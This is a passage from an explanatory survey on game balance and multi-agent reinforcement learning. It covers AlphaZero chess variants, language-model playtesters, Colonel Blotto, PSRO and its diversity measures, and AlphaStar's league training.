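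Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win had the fewest draws, while Pawn one square and Pawn-back had the most. In every variant, draws became more common when AlphaZero had more time to calculate. This suggests that perfect play would end in a draw in all of them, as most people believe it does in ordinary chess.

Tomašev and colleagues concluded that the more decisive variants tend to have fewer playable openings, though two of the four most decisive had more opening variety than ordinary chess. The ratios also make the differences look larger than they are, because small differences per turn multiply over 20 turns. Ordinary chess offers the equivalent of about 4.2 equally plausible choices per turn, compared with 4.0 in No-castling and 7.0 in Pawn one square.

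In ordinary chess, one prevailing defence narrows play after White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares. AlphaZero strongly prefers to answer with the Berlin Defence, which human experts also consider very solid. White's main reply in that line is to castle, so the line disappears in No-castling chess, and the variety of play after the pawn move rises about fortyfold. But variety after the opening knight move Nf3 falls by about two-thirds, and No-castling chess has less opening variety overall than ordinary chess.

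These measurements come from a program, and Tomašev and colleagues left open whether they would carry over to people. Their best evidence from human play was a No-castling tournament in Chennai in January 2020, in which 89% of games had a winner. A single self-taught program may also be biased towards certain openings, a problem that later researchers addressed by training teams of different AlphaZero players.

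### Language models as playtesters

Training a new program every time the rules change is slow. *RuleSmith* (2026) describes a system that instead uses language models, which can start playing after reading a rulebook. Its test case is a small war game between two unequal sides, Empire and Nomads, with 12 adjustable numbers such as the cost of a soldier. As in metagame autobalancing, an optimiser searches for the values that bring the results closest to a target, here an even split with few draws. Empire won every game under the designers' initial values, and 47.6% of 500 games after tuning.

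The rules were balanced only for players like those in the games used to tune them. One set of rules gave a 52–48 split when a larger model played Empire and a smaller one played Nomads. When the models swapped sides, Nomads won 94 games out of 100.

A search can also settle on rules that look balanced only by luck. One run found values that seemed perfectly even during the search, but Empire then won 57.7% of 300 new games. The same could easily have happened in Workshop Warfare, where the optimiser picked the best of 260 attempts.

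Three people also played the tuned game. They won 103 of 120 games against the models, so the models were not strong players. In 60 games between people, Empire won 53.3%, which is consistent with an even game, but the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

Similar win rates for the two sides also don't show that either side has more than one good strategy. The models played 229 different opening sequences in 300 games, but some of that variety came from deliberate randomness in how they chose moves. They also received written advice on what to do in each situation, which makes them less likely to find an unusual strategy that breaks the game.

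Other recent tools look beyond win rates. *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games* (2024) estimates how strong each team composition is and which ones it counters, and uses both to identify which compositions dominate others. *MeepleLM* (2026) addresses enjoyment, using a language model to read a board game's rulebook and write reviews from the point of view of different kinds of player. These reviews could help a designer find rules that people will dislike, but reading the rules alone is unlikely to reveal an unbeatable strategy.

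### How far computer players resemble people

The main objection to all these methods is that computer players may find strategies people never use, or miss ones people invent. An exact calculation like Kavanagh's can't miss a strategy, but it may depend on distinctions that few people would notice. In one RPGLite position where every character has 2 health, a Wizard should attack the opposing Wizard. If the attacking Wizard has 3 health, it should attack the Knight instead, because it can now survive a hit from the other Wizard. Choosing correctly is worth three or four percentage points. Weaker computer players are more likely to overlook a strategy that people would find.

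Jaffe tried to avoid the objection by comparing how often players win instead of how they play, since a program can match people's skill without matching their style. But balance can change with skill. Kavanagh gives the example of Akali, a League of Legends character who won 44% of games among all players and 72% at a professional competition. Hernandez and colleagues suggest balancing a game for different levels of skill by changing how much computing the programs can do before each move. This would work only if programs limited to less computing make roughly the same mistakes as less skilled people.

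Some of what players do doesn't depend on the rules. Riot once announced that it had weakened the champion Vladimir but forgot to include the change in the update. Far fewer people played Vladimir, and his win rate fell slightly anyway. In Wolfenstein: Enemy Territory, the two sides' machine guns differed only in look and sound. Players did better with the deeper-sounding gun until the developers reduced its bass.

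## Colonel Blotto: training programs to be different from one another

In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide equal budgets among several areas. Whoever puts more into an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The mathematician Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921, and people now often use it to model elections. Its strategies beat one another in cycles, so a program that trains only against its own latest version can keep changing without improving overall. Researchers have instead tried to train groups of programs that differ from one another, but they disagree about which differences to reward.

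### Ten coins and three areas

With ten coins and three areas, a player has 66 possible allocations. Three of them contain the same piles in a different order:

| Allocation | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 1 | Y |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 5 | Z |
| Z | 1 | 5 | 4 | X |

Each of these wins takes two of the three areas. An opponent can beat any allocation by copying it and moving one coin from the largest pile to each of the other two, which wins those two areas. A player who wants to be hard to beat therefore has to mix allocations at random.

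### Why self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, a program trains to beat a copy of itself, and the improved version becomes the next opponent. Suppose a program starts with allocation X. Z beats X, Y beats Z, and X beats Y, so after three successful rounds of training the program is back at X. Each version beats the previous one but loses to the version from two rounds earlier.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats the last one will also beat all the earlier ones. This is true if a single rating, such as the Elo rating in chess, determines who tends to win. Self-play is then better than training against one fixed opponent, because a program learns little from an opponent it already beats nearly every time, whereas a copy of itself is always an even match.

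Let φ(v, w) be the result of program v against program w, positive if v wins and negative if it loses. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for some rating f. They call it cyclic if every program's results average zero over all opponents, so a program that beats some opponents must lose to others. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The rating f(v) is v's average result against all opponents, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting f(v) − f(w) from φ(v, w).

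In the earlier five-strategy game, Rock, Paper and Scissors each have a rating of 0, D has 0.4, and its counter-strategy C has −0.4. D loses to C by 1, whereas their ratings imply a win by 0.8, so the cyclic part of that match-up is −1.8. Ranking the strategies by average result would put C last and give no reason to expect it to beat D, which would rank first.

The simplest purely cyclic example is the disc game. Each strategy is a point in a disc centred on the origin, and

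φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. A point therefore beats any point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any point less than half a turn clockwise. Three points spaced evenly around the centre form a rock–paper–scissors cycle.

A program that improves by small steps against a copy of itself always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre. It circles the centre, drifting slightly outward, and each new version beats the last. The equilibrium is the centre, which ties with every other point, but self-play never gets closer to it.

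### Policy-space response oracles

One way to avoid chasing the latest version is to keep the old ones as opponents. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a general method for this called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a population of one program, which moves at random.
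2. Play all the programs in the population against one another and record the results in a payoff table.
3. Calculate the equilibrium of that table, which gives each program a share of play.
4. Train a new program to do as well as possible against opponents drawn according to those shares.
5. Add the new program to the population and return to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so any standard method for training a single learner works. The final output is the equilibrium mix of the whole population.

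In the five-strategy game, D is a best response to a population that contains only Rock (Paper does equally well). Once D is added, the equilibrium is all D, and the best response to it is C. With Rock, D and C in the population, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and Paper does best against that mixture. Paper then replaces Rock in the equilibrium, and Scissors is the next best response, so four rounds of training find all five strategies. A learner that responded only to the newest strategy would go from D to C, then to Rock, Paper or Scissors, and could go straight back to D from there.

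Other choices in step 3 give other familiar methods. Putting all the weight on the newest program gives a chain of best responses like Kavanagh's in RPGLite, and weighting every program equally gives a form of fictitious play.

If the game is finite and each best response is exact, PSRO with equilibrium shares eventually finds an equilibrium of the full game. Each round either adds a new strategy or finds that no strategy beats the current mix, and a finite game has only finitely many strategies to add. Trained neural networks give only approximate best responses, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

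PSRO can also stop with a limited population. In the disc game, three programs near the centre are enough to end the search, because mixing them is equivalent to playing the centre, which nothing beats. Mixing three programs near the edge can work just as well, and those programs also win much more against an opponent who always plays the same way. PSRO doesn't search for them once it has the first three.

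### Training each program on its strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed rectified PSRO to keep the population growing. In each round, it trains a new version of every program that has a positive share in the equilibrium. Each one trains only against the programs it already beats or ties, weighted by their shares. The aim is for programs to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses".

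The disc game shows why this could help. When each of the three programs trains against the one it beats, they move outward and the triangle they form expands. If each trained against the one that beats it, they would move inward and the triangle would shrink. Rock, for example, would become more like Scissors to do better against Paper.

The same paper defines effective diversity, the quantity that rectified training tries to increase. If pᵢ is program i's share in the equilibrium, then

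effective diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ ⌊φ(i, j)⌋₊

where the sum covers all ordered pairs and ⌊x⌋₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. When every win is worth 1, this is the probability that the first of two programs drawn from the equilibrium beats the second. For rock–paper–scissors, three of the nine equally likely pairs are wins, so the effective diversity is 1/3. Once D arrives, the equilibrium contains only D, which ties with itself, and the figure drops to 0. With C added as well, two random draws produce the same strategy with probability 7/27. Half of the remaining 20/27 are wins for the first program, which gives 10/27.

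Effective diversity ignores exact duplicates but depends on the size of the wins. When C beats D by only 0.2, effective diversity is about 0.13, well below that of plain rock–paper–scissors, because one of the two most common strategies beats the other by only a small margin.

### Results in Blotto and Lotto

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play, PSRO with equal weights, PSRO with equilibrium shares, and rectified PSRO. They tested the four methods on Blotto with three areas and ten coins, and on a related game called differentiable Lotto, in which each player places several servers on a plane. Nine customers at random locations divide themselves between the servers, favouring the nearest.

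To compare two populations, they let each side choose the best mix of its own programs and calculated the average result at equilibrium. Every method had the same training budget, which did not include filling in payoff tables.

Rectified PSRO beat the other three methods in both games over a wide range of budgets. The other two versions of PSRO did about equally well, and self-play came last. But self-play entered only its final program, while the others entered whole populations. In a game where every allocation loses to some other allocation, a single program is at a disadvantage against a mix.

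Balduzzi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using every version that self-play had produced. Self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly beat both ordinary versions of PSRO. Much of PSRO's advantage in Blotto seems to have come from keeping old programs, and little from choosing training opponents carefully. Cycling is less of a problem if the learner saves a copy at every stage, because together the copies may cover the whole cycle.

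### Where rectified training fails

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game in which ignoring weaknesses fails. The game is rock–paper–scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 0.4, so at equilibrium everyone plays the fourth strategy.

Rectified PSRO never finds the fourth strategy if it starts with Rock. It first adds Paper and then Scissors, because each beats the previous strategy by a full point. Rock then trains against itself and Scissors, where staying with Rock earns a total of 1 and the fourth strategy earns only 0.8. The same is true for Paper and Scissors, so rectified PSRO adds nothing more. Ordinary PSRO trains against an even mix of all three. Every mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors earns 0 against that mix, but the fourth strategy earns 0.4, so PSRO adds it.

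*Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which involved several of the original researchers, compared nine rules for choosing training opponents in groups of four programs that all kept learning at the same time. Programs that concentrated on opponents they lost to became harder to exploit, while those that concentrated on opponents they beat became better at exploiting others. In a version of Blotto with seven areas and 100 coins, groups with higher effective diversity tended to perform better.

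The results were different in StarCraft II, a much more complex strategy video game. All the programs played Protoss, one of the game's three races. The table gives the average win rate of each group's best program against a set of test opponents, and the share of the 19 Protoss unit types that the group used regularly. The last column is based on how differently the two most similar programs chose their units.

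| Training rule | Win rate | Unit types used | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| A cycle, plus one program that trains against all | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| Self-play | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Rectified | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| A cycle | 30% | 74% | 12% |

The rectified group collapsed onto one program. Once a single program beats the rest, the equilibrium puts all its weight on it. That program then has only itself to train against, so rectified training turns into self-play. Variety alone was also not enough to win, since the plain cycle used more unit types than self-play but won far less often.

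### Counting the programs that lose

Perez Nieves and colleagues also objected to effective diversity itself, because it counts only programs in the current equilibrium. A weak program may be good at one narrow task or may be a step towards a stronger one. Their alternative uses every row of the payoff table.

They borrowed a tool from physics called a determinantal point process, which selects a random subset from a collection and rarely selects similar items together. Two programs count as similar if they get similar results against the same opponents. The diversity of the population is the average number of programs the process selects:

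determinantal diversity = Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹)

Here M is the payoff table, Mᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. A program that plays Rock 99% of the time adds very little to a population that already has one playing it 98% of the time.

When PSRO trains a new program, this method maximises the program's average result plus a constant τ times the diversity of the enlarged population. A larger τ puts more emphasis on being different.

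The five-strategy game shows how much the measures can disagree:

| Strategies available | Effective number at equilibrium | Effective diversity | Determinantal diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 3 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| The same and D | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, D and C | 4.33 | 10/27 | 3.25 |

Adding D doubles determinantal diversity because no other strategy has results like D's, even though everyone should now play D. Adding C instead would also double it. The diversity bonus is therefore the same for D, which beats all three original strategies, as for C, which loses to all three. D would still rank ahead of C in training because its results are better.

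Rewarding C at that stage preserves a strategy that the population will need when D appears, though it may look like a mistake at the time. Under the replicator equation, C would have nearly died out before D appeared. This example supports keeping weak programs, but the drawback is that most strategies that lose to everything never become useful.

The determinantal measure also has the technical drawback that duplicating a strategy can increase it. Adding a second Scissors to rock–paper–scissors, for example, raises the measure from 1.5 to 1.67.

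Perez Nieves and colleagues tested the method on payoff tables from 28 games. One table came from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II project, and contained results for 888 programs. On that table, their method had the lowest exploitability of those compared while using fewer than 50 of the 888 programs. It also had lower exploitability than ordinary and rectified PSRO in Blotto with three areas and ten coins.

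### Behaviour and results together

Two programs can behave differently and still get the same results. They can also behave almost identically and get very different results, as when one wrong turn in a maze keeps a program from reaching the exit. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) therefore rewarded both differences in behavior and differences in results.

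Behavioural diversity compares how often play reaches each situation and each action there. If ρ_new is that distribution when the new program plays the opponents' current mix, and ρ_old is the same for the existing mix of programs, the measure is

D_f(ρ_new ‖ ρ_old)

where D_f is a standard family of measures of the difference between two distributions. Response diversity is the squared distance between the new program's row of results, a, and the nearest mixture of existing rows:

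min over β of ‖Aᵀβ − a‖²

Here A is the existing payoff table and β gives the weights of the mixture. The new program maximises its average result plus λ₁ times the first measure plus λ₂ times the second.

Liu and colleagues also argued that exploitability can be an unfair way to judge a population. Suppose one player has Rock, Paper and Scissors, and the opponent has only Rock. In PSRO's equilibrium, the first player always plays Paper, which Scissors would exploit, even though the player could mix all three equally and be unexploitable. They proposed measuring population effectivity instead, which is the best average result that a mix of the population's strategies can guarantee against any opponent. In this example it is 0, the best possible value.

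They compared the methods on a game in which each player picks a point on a plane with several evenly spaced humps. Good strategies stay close to the humps, but no single hump is best. Pipeline PSRO, one of the methods in the table, trains several best responses in parallel. Both measures are multiplied by 100, and effectivity is measured against the strongest opponents tested.

| Method | Exploitability (lower is better) | Population effectivity (higher is better) |
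|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 54.66 | −54.59 |
| Rectified PSRO | 54.90 | −54.59 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 13.21 | −12.51 |
| Determinantal PSRO | 13.24 | −12.28 |
| Pipeline with response diversity | 13.77 | −12.42 |
| Pipeline with behavioural diversity | 41.13 | −12.58 |
| Pipeline with both | 13.26 | −12.18 |

Rectified PSRO did no better than ordinary PSRO. Pipeline PSRO cut exploitability by about three-quarters without any diversity bonus, and adding both bonuses made almost no further difference. With behavioural diversity alone, the population was nearly as good as the others, but PSRO's equilibrium was a poor mix of its members.

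The combined method looked better in Google Research Football, a simulation with 11 players on each side. Programs trained with it had the largest goal difference against the built-in opponents and won about 60% of their matches against programs trained by the other methods.

### A more diverse population can be no closer to equilibrium

Most of these measures reward a program for expanding what Balduzzi and colleagues call the gamescape, the set of all results a population can get by mixing its programs. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that expanding the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting closer to equilibrium.

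Their counterexample gives one player three extra strategies. Strong Rock beats Rock and Scissors but loses to Paper, and Strong Paper and Strong Scissors work the same way. The player's population contains Scissors, Strong Rock and Strong Paper. The opponent's contains Rock, Paper and an even mixture of those two. The player can add one of two candidates:

- Strong Scissors gets the same results as ordinary Scissors against all the known opponents, so it does not expand the gamescape. The two differ only against Scissors, which the opponent's population lacks.
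- An even mixture of Rock and Strong Rock gets new results and does expand the gamescape. But the results are new only because it does worse than Strong Rock against Rock. It never does better than Strong Rock against anything.

With the existing population, the player can guarantee an average of 0.2 per game against an opponent free to choose any strategy. Adding the mixture leaves this at 0.2, while adding Strong Scissors raises it to 1/3. The mixture would still score higher on a measure based on the gamescape.

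The same objection applies to a later "unified" measure from 2022, at least when it is based on payoff rows. That measure builds a matrix of similarities between programs and sums a function of its eigenvalues, Σ f(λₘ). Determinantal diversity is the case f(λ) = λ/(1 + λ).

Yao and colleagues instead measure distance between the strategies themselves. They define the policy hull as the set of all strategies a player can produce by mixing programs in the population. The new program π maximises

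u(π, σ) + λ min over μ in the hull of dist(π, μ)

where u(π, σ) is its average result against the opponents' equilibrium mix σ. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two strategies' action probabilities, averaged over the situations that π reaches. In practice, they sample mixtures from the hull and use the closest one they find.

A larger hull can never make the population's best available mix easier to exploit. If the training step always finds the true maximum, the hull keeps growing until it contains an equilibrium. Ordinary PSRO with exact best responses has the same property, so the practical question is whether the bonus helps it get there faster. With λ at zero, the method reduces to ordinary PSRO:

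| Game | Exploitability with no bonus | With the best λ tested | With the largest λ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane with seven humps (× 100) | 40.88 | 1.72 (λ = 2) | 8.22 (λ = 50) |
| Leduc poker, with six cards | 0.590 | 0.356 (λ = 0.5) | 0.664 (λ = 5) |

These figures are averages of five runs for the first game and three for the second. They aren't comparable with the previous table because the payoffs differ slightly. Yao and colleagues also average the two players' gains from a best response, whereas Liu and colleagues add them. The improvement in the first game is very large. In Leduc poker it is smaller, and too strong a bonus leaves the population more exploitable than no bonus.

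In Goofspiel, a bidding card game, the new method won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63% against pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified PSRO.

A program can enlarge the policy hull by behaving differently in ways that never affect the result, which is the opposite of the gamescape's weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues had used payoffs to avoid rewarding such differences. The results with a large λ fit this concern, though a large bonus could also do harm by drawing training away from winning. Yao and colleagues give no general rule for choosing λ.

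### Making the method cheaper

In Leduc poker, calculating the new distance took 7.9% of the computing time, training best responses took 59.9%, and playing the games to fill in the payoff table took 31.3%. Several recent successors to PSRO aim to reduce the computation in the last two steps. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes game simulation from the procedure, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to learn from fewer games.

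*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write the programs as readable code. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) continues work on the class of games that includes Blotto.

### When a player has no choices left

A varied population of opponents might also protect a player who loses some options partway through training. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card, and can pass or bet. If both play perfectly, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

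A simple learning program played both sides for 20,000 hands. Halfway through, Kujur removed the first player's ability to bet or call, so that player had to check every time and fold whenever the opponent bet.

In self-play, the first player's average result fell from −0.04 to −0.93 chips per hand across 20 training runs. The opponent had learned to bet every time and take the first player's chip. The result did not reach −1 because the opponent still chose at random 15% of the time. Half of those choices were passes, after which the players compared cards and either could win.

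Against a PSRO population of five programs, the first player lost an average of only 0.42 chips per hand across three runs, with a reported spread of 0.06. The difference from the self-play result is far larger than that spread, so it is probably real, but three runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

The restricted player's average result fell from −0.275 with three programs to −0.418 with five and −0.598 with fifteen, which contradicts Kujur's conclusion that larger populations help this player more. The figures probably measure only how well the opponent plays, since the restricted player no longer makes any decisions. As the population grows, its mix may get closer to betting every time, which is the best response and which self-play had already learned. The restricted player's smaller loss against a population than against self-play would then mean that the population was playing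 worse.

Other results fit this explanation. The first player lost only 0.23 chips per hand against a fixed opponent that played the original game's equilibrium. Rewarding the learning program for acting less predictably barely changed the loss in self-play. But when Kujur removed only the opening bet and let the first player choose later whether to call or fold, the average result in self-play was −0.065, close to that of the original game.

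## StarCraft II: a league of opponents and the size it needs

Researchers test most population methods on games small enough to solve. In 2019 DeepMind applied one to StarCraft II, which is far too large to solve, and trained its program AlphaStar against nearly 900 saved opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) measured how much several parts of this training contributed. A year later, a team including some of the same people argued that strategies beat one another in cycles mostly at middling skill, and much less among the strongest. If so, a program whose training seems to have collapsed to a few strategies may have reached the highest level of skill.

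### Starting from human games

Players of StarCraft II gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. They see only what is near their own units. A game takes about ten minutes, and AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

Good strategies are hard to find by trial and error in such a game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but only once the program can build and control them well over thousands of steps. Until then it loses more often with aircraft, so training steers it back to ground units.

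Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% and then 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The network learned to predict each player's actions, usually given a summary of what that player built in the game, which listed the first 20 units and buildings in order and everything made over the whole game. The same network plays different strategies when given different summaries.

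AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its play according to whether it wins. Rewarding only wins would favour whatever worked against the current opponents, and AlphaStar would get no more practice with strategies it had stopped using. To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues penalised AlphaStar for departing from the imitation network's choices. In some games they also gave the main agents a randomly chosen summary of a human's play and an extra reward for following it, so the agents still got some practice with unpopular build orders.

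### Main agents and exploiters

AlphaStar trained four programs at once for each of the game's three races: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. Each program periodically added a frozen copy of itself to a shared pool, the league. PSRO also keeps old programs as opponents, but AlphaStar's programs had different roles.

The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against old main agents they could no longer beat and against past main exploiters, which helped keep them from forgetting how to beat earlier opponents.

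Choosing frozen opponents at random would waste many games on players that the agent already beats. If x is the agent's chance of beating a frozen player, it instead meets that player with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. Suppose the league contains 99 players that the agent beats 90% of the time and one exploiter that it beats only 20% of the time. With random choice, the exploiter would appear in 1% of games, and learning to beat it would hardly change the agent's average result. With p = 2, it appears in 39% of games. This rule, called prioritised fictitious self-play, pushes an agent to improve against its worst opponents.

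The main exploiters trained only against the main agents, including older versions when the current ones were too strong to learn from. A main exploiter's strategy could be poor against all other opponents, like the counter-strategy C in the earlier five-strategy game. Once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or reached its time limit, a copy of it joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the imitation network to find another weakness. The main agents could then learn to beat the copy.

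League exploiters were trained to find strategies that would beat every player in the league. Their copies joined the league under a similar rule, and each time one did, the exploiter had a 25% chance of starting again from the imitation network. The main exploiters didn't train against league exploiters, so league exploiters could specialise without defending their own weaknesses.

### What each part contributed

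Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of the training method in a simplified setting, with one map, only Protoss players and less training. The ratings below come from games against a fixed set of test opponents. The last column gives a program's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
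|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | not reported |
| The same, plus both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | not reported |

Adding old opponents to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points, but it greatly reduced forgetting, as the win rate against the hardest past version rose from 46% to 71%. Judged by rating alone, old opponents would have seemed hardly to matter. Practising only against old versions also prevented forgetting, but progress was much slower.

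The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points, which on this scale means winning roughly seven games in ten. They also made the league much harder to exploit. The comparison may slightly overstate their benefit, because 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from the full training run.

Human data made the largest difference. Without it, reinforcement learning reached a rating of only 149, below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent at 418. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network but could drift freely from it reached only 1,020. The penalty for drifting raised this to 1,400, and the human build orders raised it to 1,540. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore depended on keeping the program close to human play.

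AlphaStar also got worse when it could act faster. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions every five seconds so that it could not win through inhuman speed. Doubling the limit cut its rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit cut it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster programs refined their control of units instead of learning varied strategies. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, one very rewarding skill can keep a program from finding others.

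Like AlphaStar, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 trained against both current and past opponents. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) note in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* that it played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. In their own experiments in a simple environment, several forms of self-play went through cycles during training.

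### The full league and the public ladder

Over the 44 days of the full training run, main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents did better against 17 test strategies they had not trained against, such as early flying units. When Vinyals and colleagues calculated the equilibrium of the whole league at different times, it gave most of its weight to recent players. If training had been going in circles, old players would have kept returning to the equilibrium.

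Cycles involving exploiters, by contrast, were common. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3,000,000 rock–paper–scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. This gap is too large to be explained by the league having more exploiters than main agents. Nearly 900 players form about 120 million groups of three, so roughly 2.5% of the groups were cycles involving exploiters. Even if only 100 of the players were main agents, just 0.1% of the groups among them were cycles.

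DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public online ladder. The imitation network alone ranked above 84% of players. After the full training, the three main agents, one for each race, ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. All three reached Grandmaster, the highest of seven divisions. AlphaStar was the first program to reach the top division of a major esport without simplified rules.

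Each final AlphaStar agent played only 30 games, against opponents who did not know they were facing a program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't show whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could find a weakness.

### Wide in the middle, narrow near the top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that AlphaStar's league has the same shape as many games that people enjoy. In these games, players improve with practice, so strategies differ in overall strength, but strategies of similar strength can also counter one another. If strategies are stacked by strength, and the width at each level shows how much they beat one another in cycles, the stack should look like a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, widest in the middle, and narrower again toward the best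 play.

The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits. Their proof divides the 19 × 19 board into two halves of 180 points, with the centre point left over. Each player places stones only in their own half, in an order that encodes their strategy's number. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, so each strategy can have its own number. After 360 moves, both players know both numbers. They look up who should win in a table that is part of every strategy, and the other player resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a single cycle through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

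Nobody who wanted to win would play most of these strategies, because they ignore the opponent's threats for 180 moves and then often resign a game they could still win. The proof shows how many cycles the rules allow, but not that competitive players will encounter them. A strong player can't spend so many moves sending a message and still play well, which is one reason to expect fewer cycles at high levels of skill.

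### Sorting strategies into clusters

To measure the width at each level, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced a procedure called Nash clustering:

1. Find the equilibrium of the payoff table. If there are several, take the most evenly mixed.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into one cluster, and remove those strategies from the table.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until none are left.

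Each cluster is at least as good overall as any later one, although a strategy in it may lose to a particular strategy in a later one. The number of strategies in a cluster measures how much cycling there is at that level.

The earlier example, in which D beats Rock, Paper and Scissors, gives a small spinning top when we add a strategy L that loses to everything. The first column of clusters below leaves out the counter-strategy C, and the second includes it.

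| Cluster | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | D | D, C, Rock, Paper, Scissors |
| Next | Rock, Paper, Scissors | L |
| Weakest | L | none |

Without C, the clusters contain one, three and one strategies. C is a poor strategy with one good match-up, but when it is added, the top is no longer narrow. The apparent shape of a game can therefore depend on whether the sample includes a counter-strategy to its strongest player.

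Nash clusters also help explain why varied opponents are useful. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a training population includes every strategy in one cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger cluster. When the procedure formed the cluster, the cluster's equilibrium mix at least broke even against every strategy still in the table. The new strategy beats everything in that mix, so the procedure must already have removed it from the table as part of a stronger cluster.

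In the example without C, only D beats Rock, Paper and Scissors, so a learner facing a population of all three must find D to beat them all. If the population contains only Rock, Paper counts as an improvement, and the learner may then cycle through Rock, Paper and Scissors.

AlphaStar's training did not meet the theorem's conditions. Its learners tried to win as often as possible against a mix of opponents, which they could do while still losing to some of them. Nobody can list a complete cluster in StarCraft II. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) points out that covering one cluster guarantees only a single step, because the new population may not cover the next cluster. The theorem supports keeping varied opponents, but it does not establish how many AlphaStar needed.

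### How large a population has to be

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of population size on eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, and on the payoff table from AlphaStar's league. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so they had to sample them. For this they used game-playing programs that searched different numbers of moves ahead, including some designed to lose, and created 50 versions of each with different random choices. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 strategies for each board game.

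A simple learner then started with a population of the weakest strategies. At each step, it replaced the oldest member with a new strategy that beat the whole population on average. If several qualified, it took the weakest, a choice meant to make the test hard.

Small populations cycled through strategies in all of these games. Somewhat larger ones improved before getting stuck in a cycle of stronger strategies. Above a critical size that depended on the game, almost all runs reached the strongest strategy. A population of one was enough in an artificial game where one rating decided every match, while no population was large enough in the disc game, which is purely cyclic.

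A learner that starts at a higher skill level should need fewer opponents, because the clusters there are smaller. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that imitation and search both help a program in this way. AlphaStar's results fit the idea, since human data mattered so much, but a simpler explanation is that good StarCraft strategies are very hard to discover from scratch.

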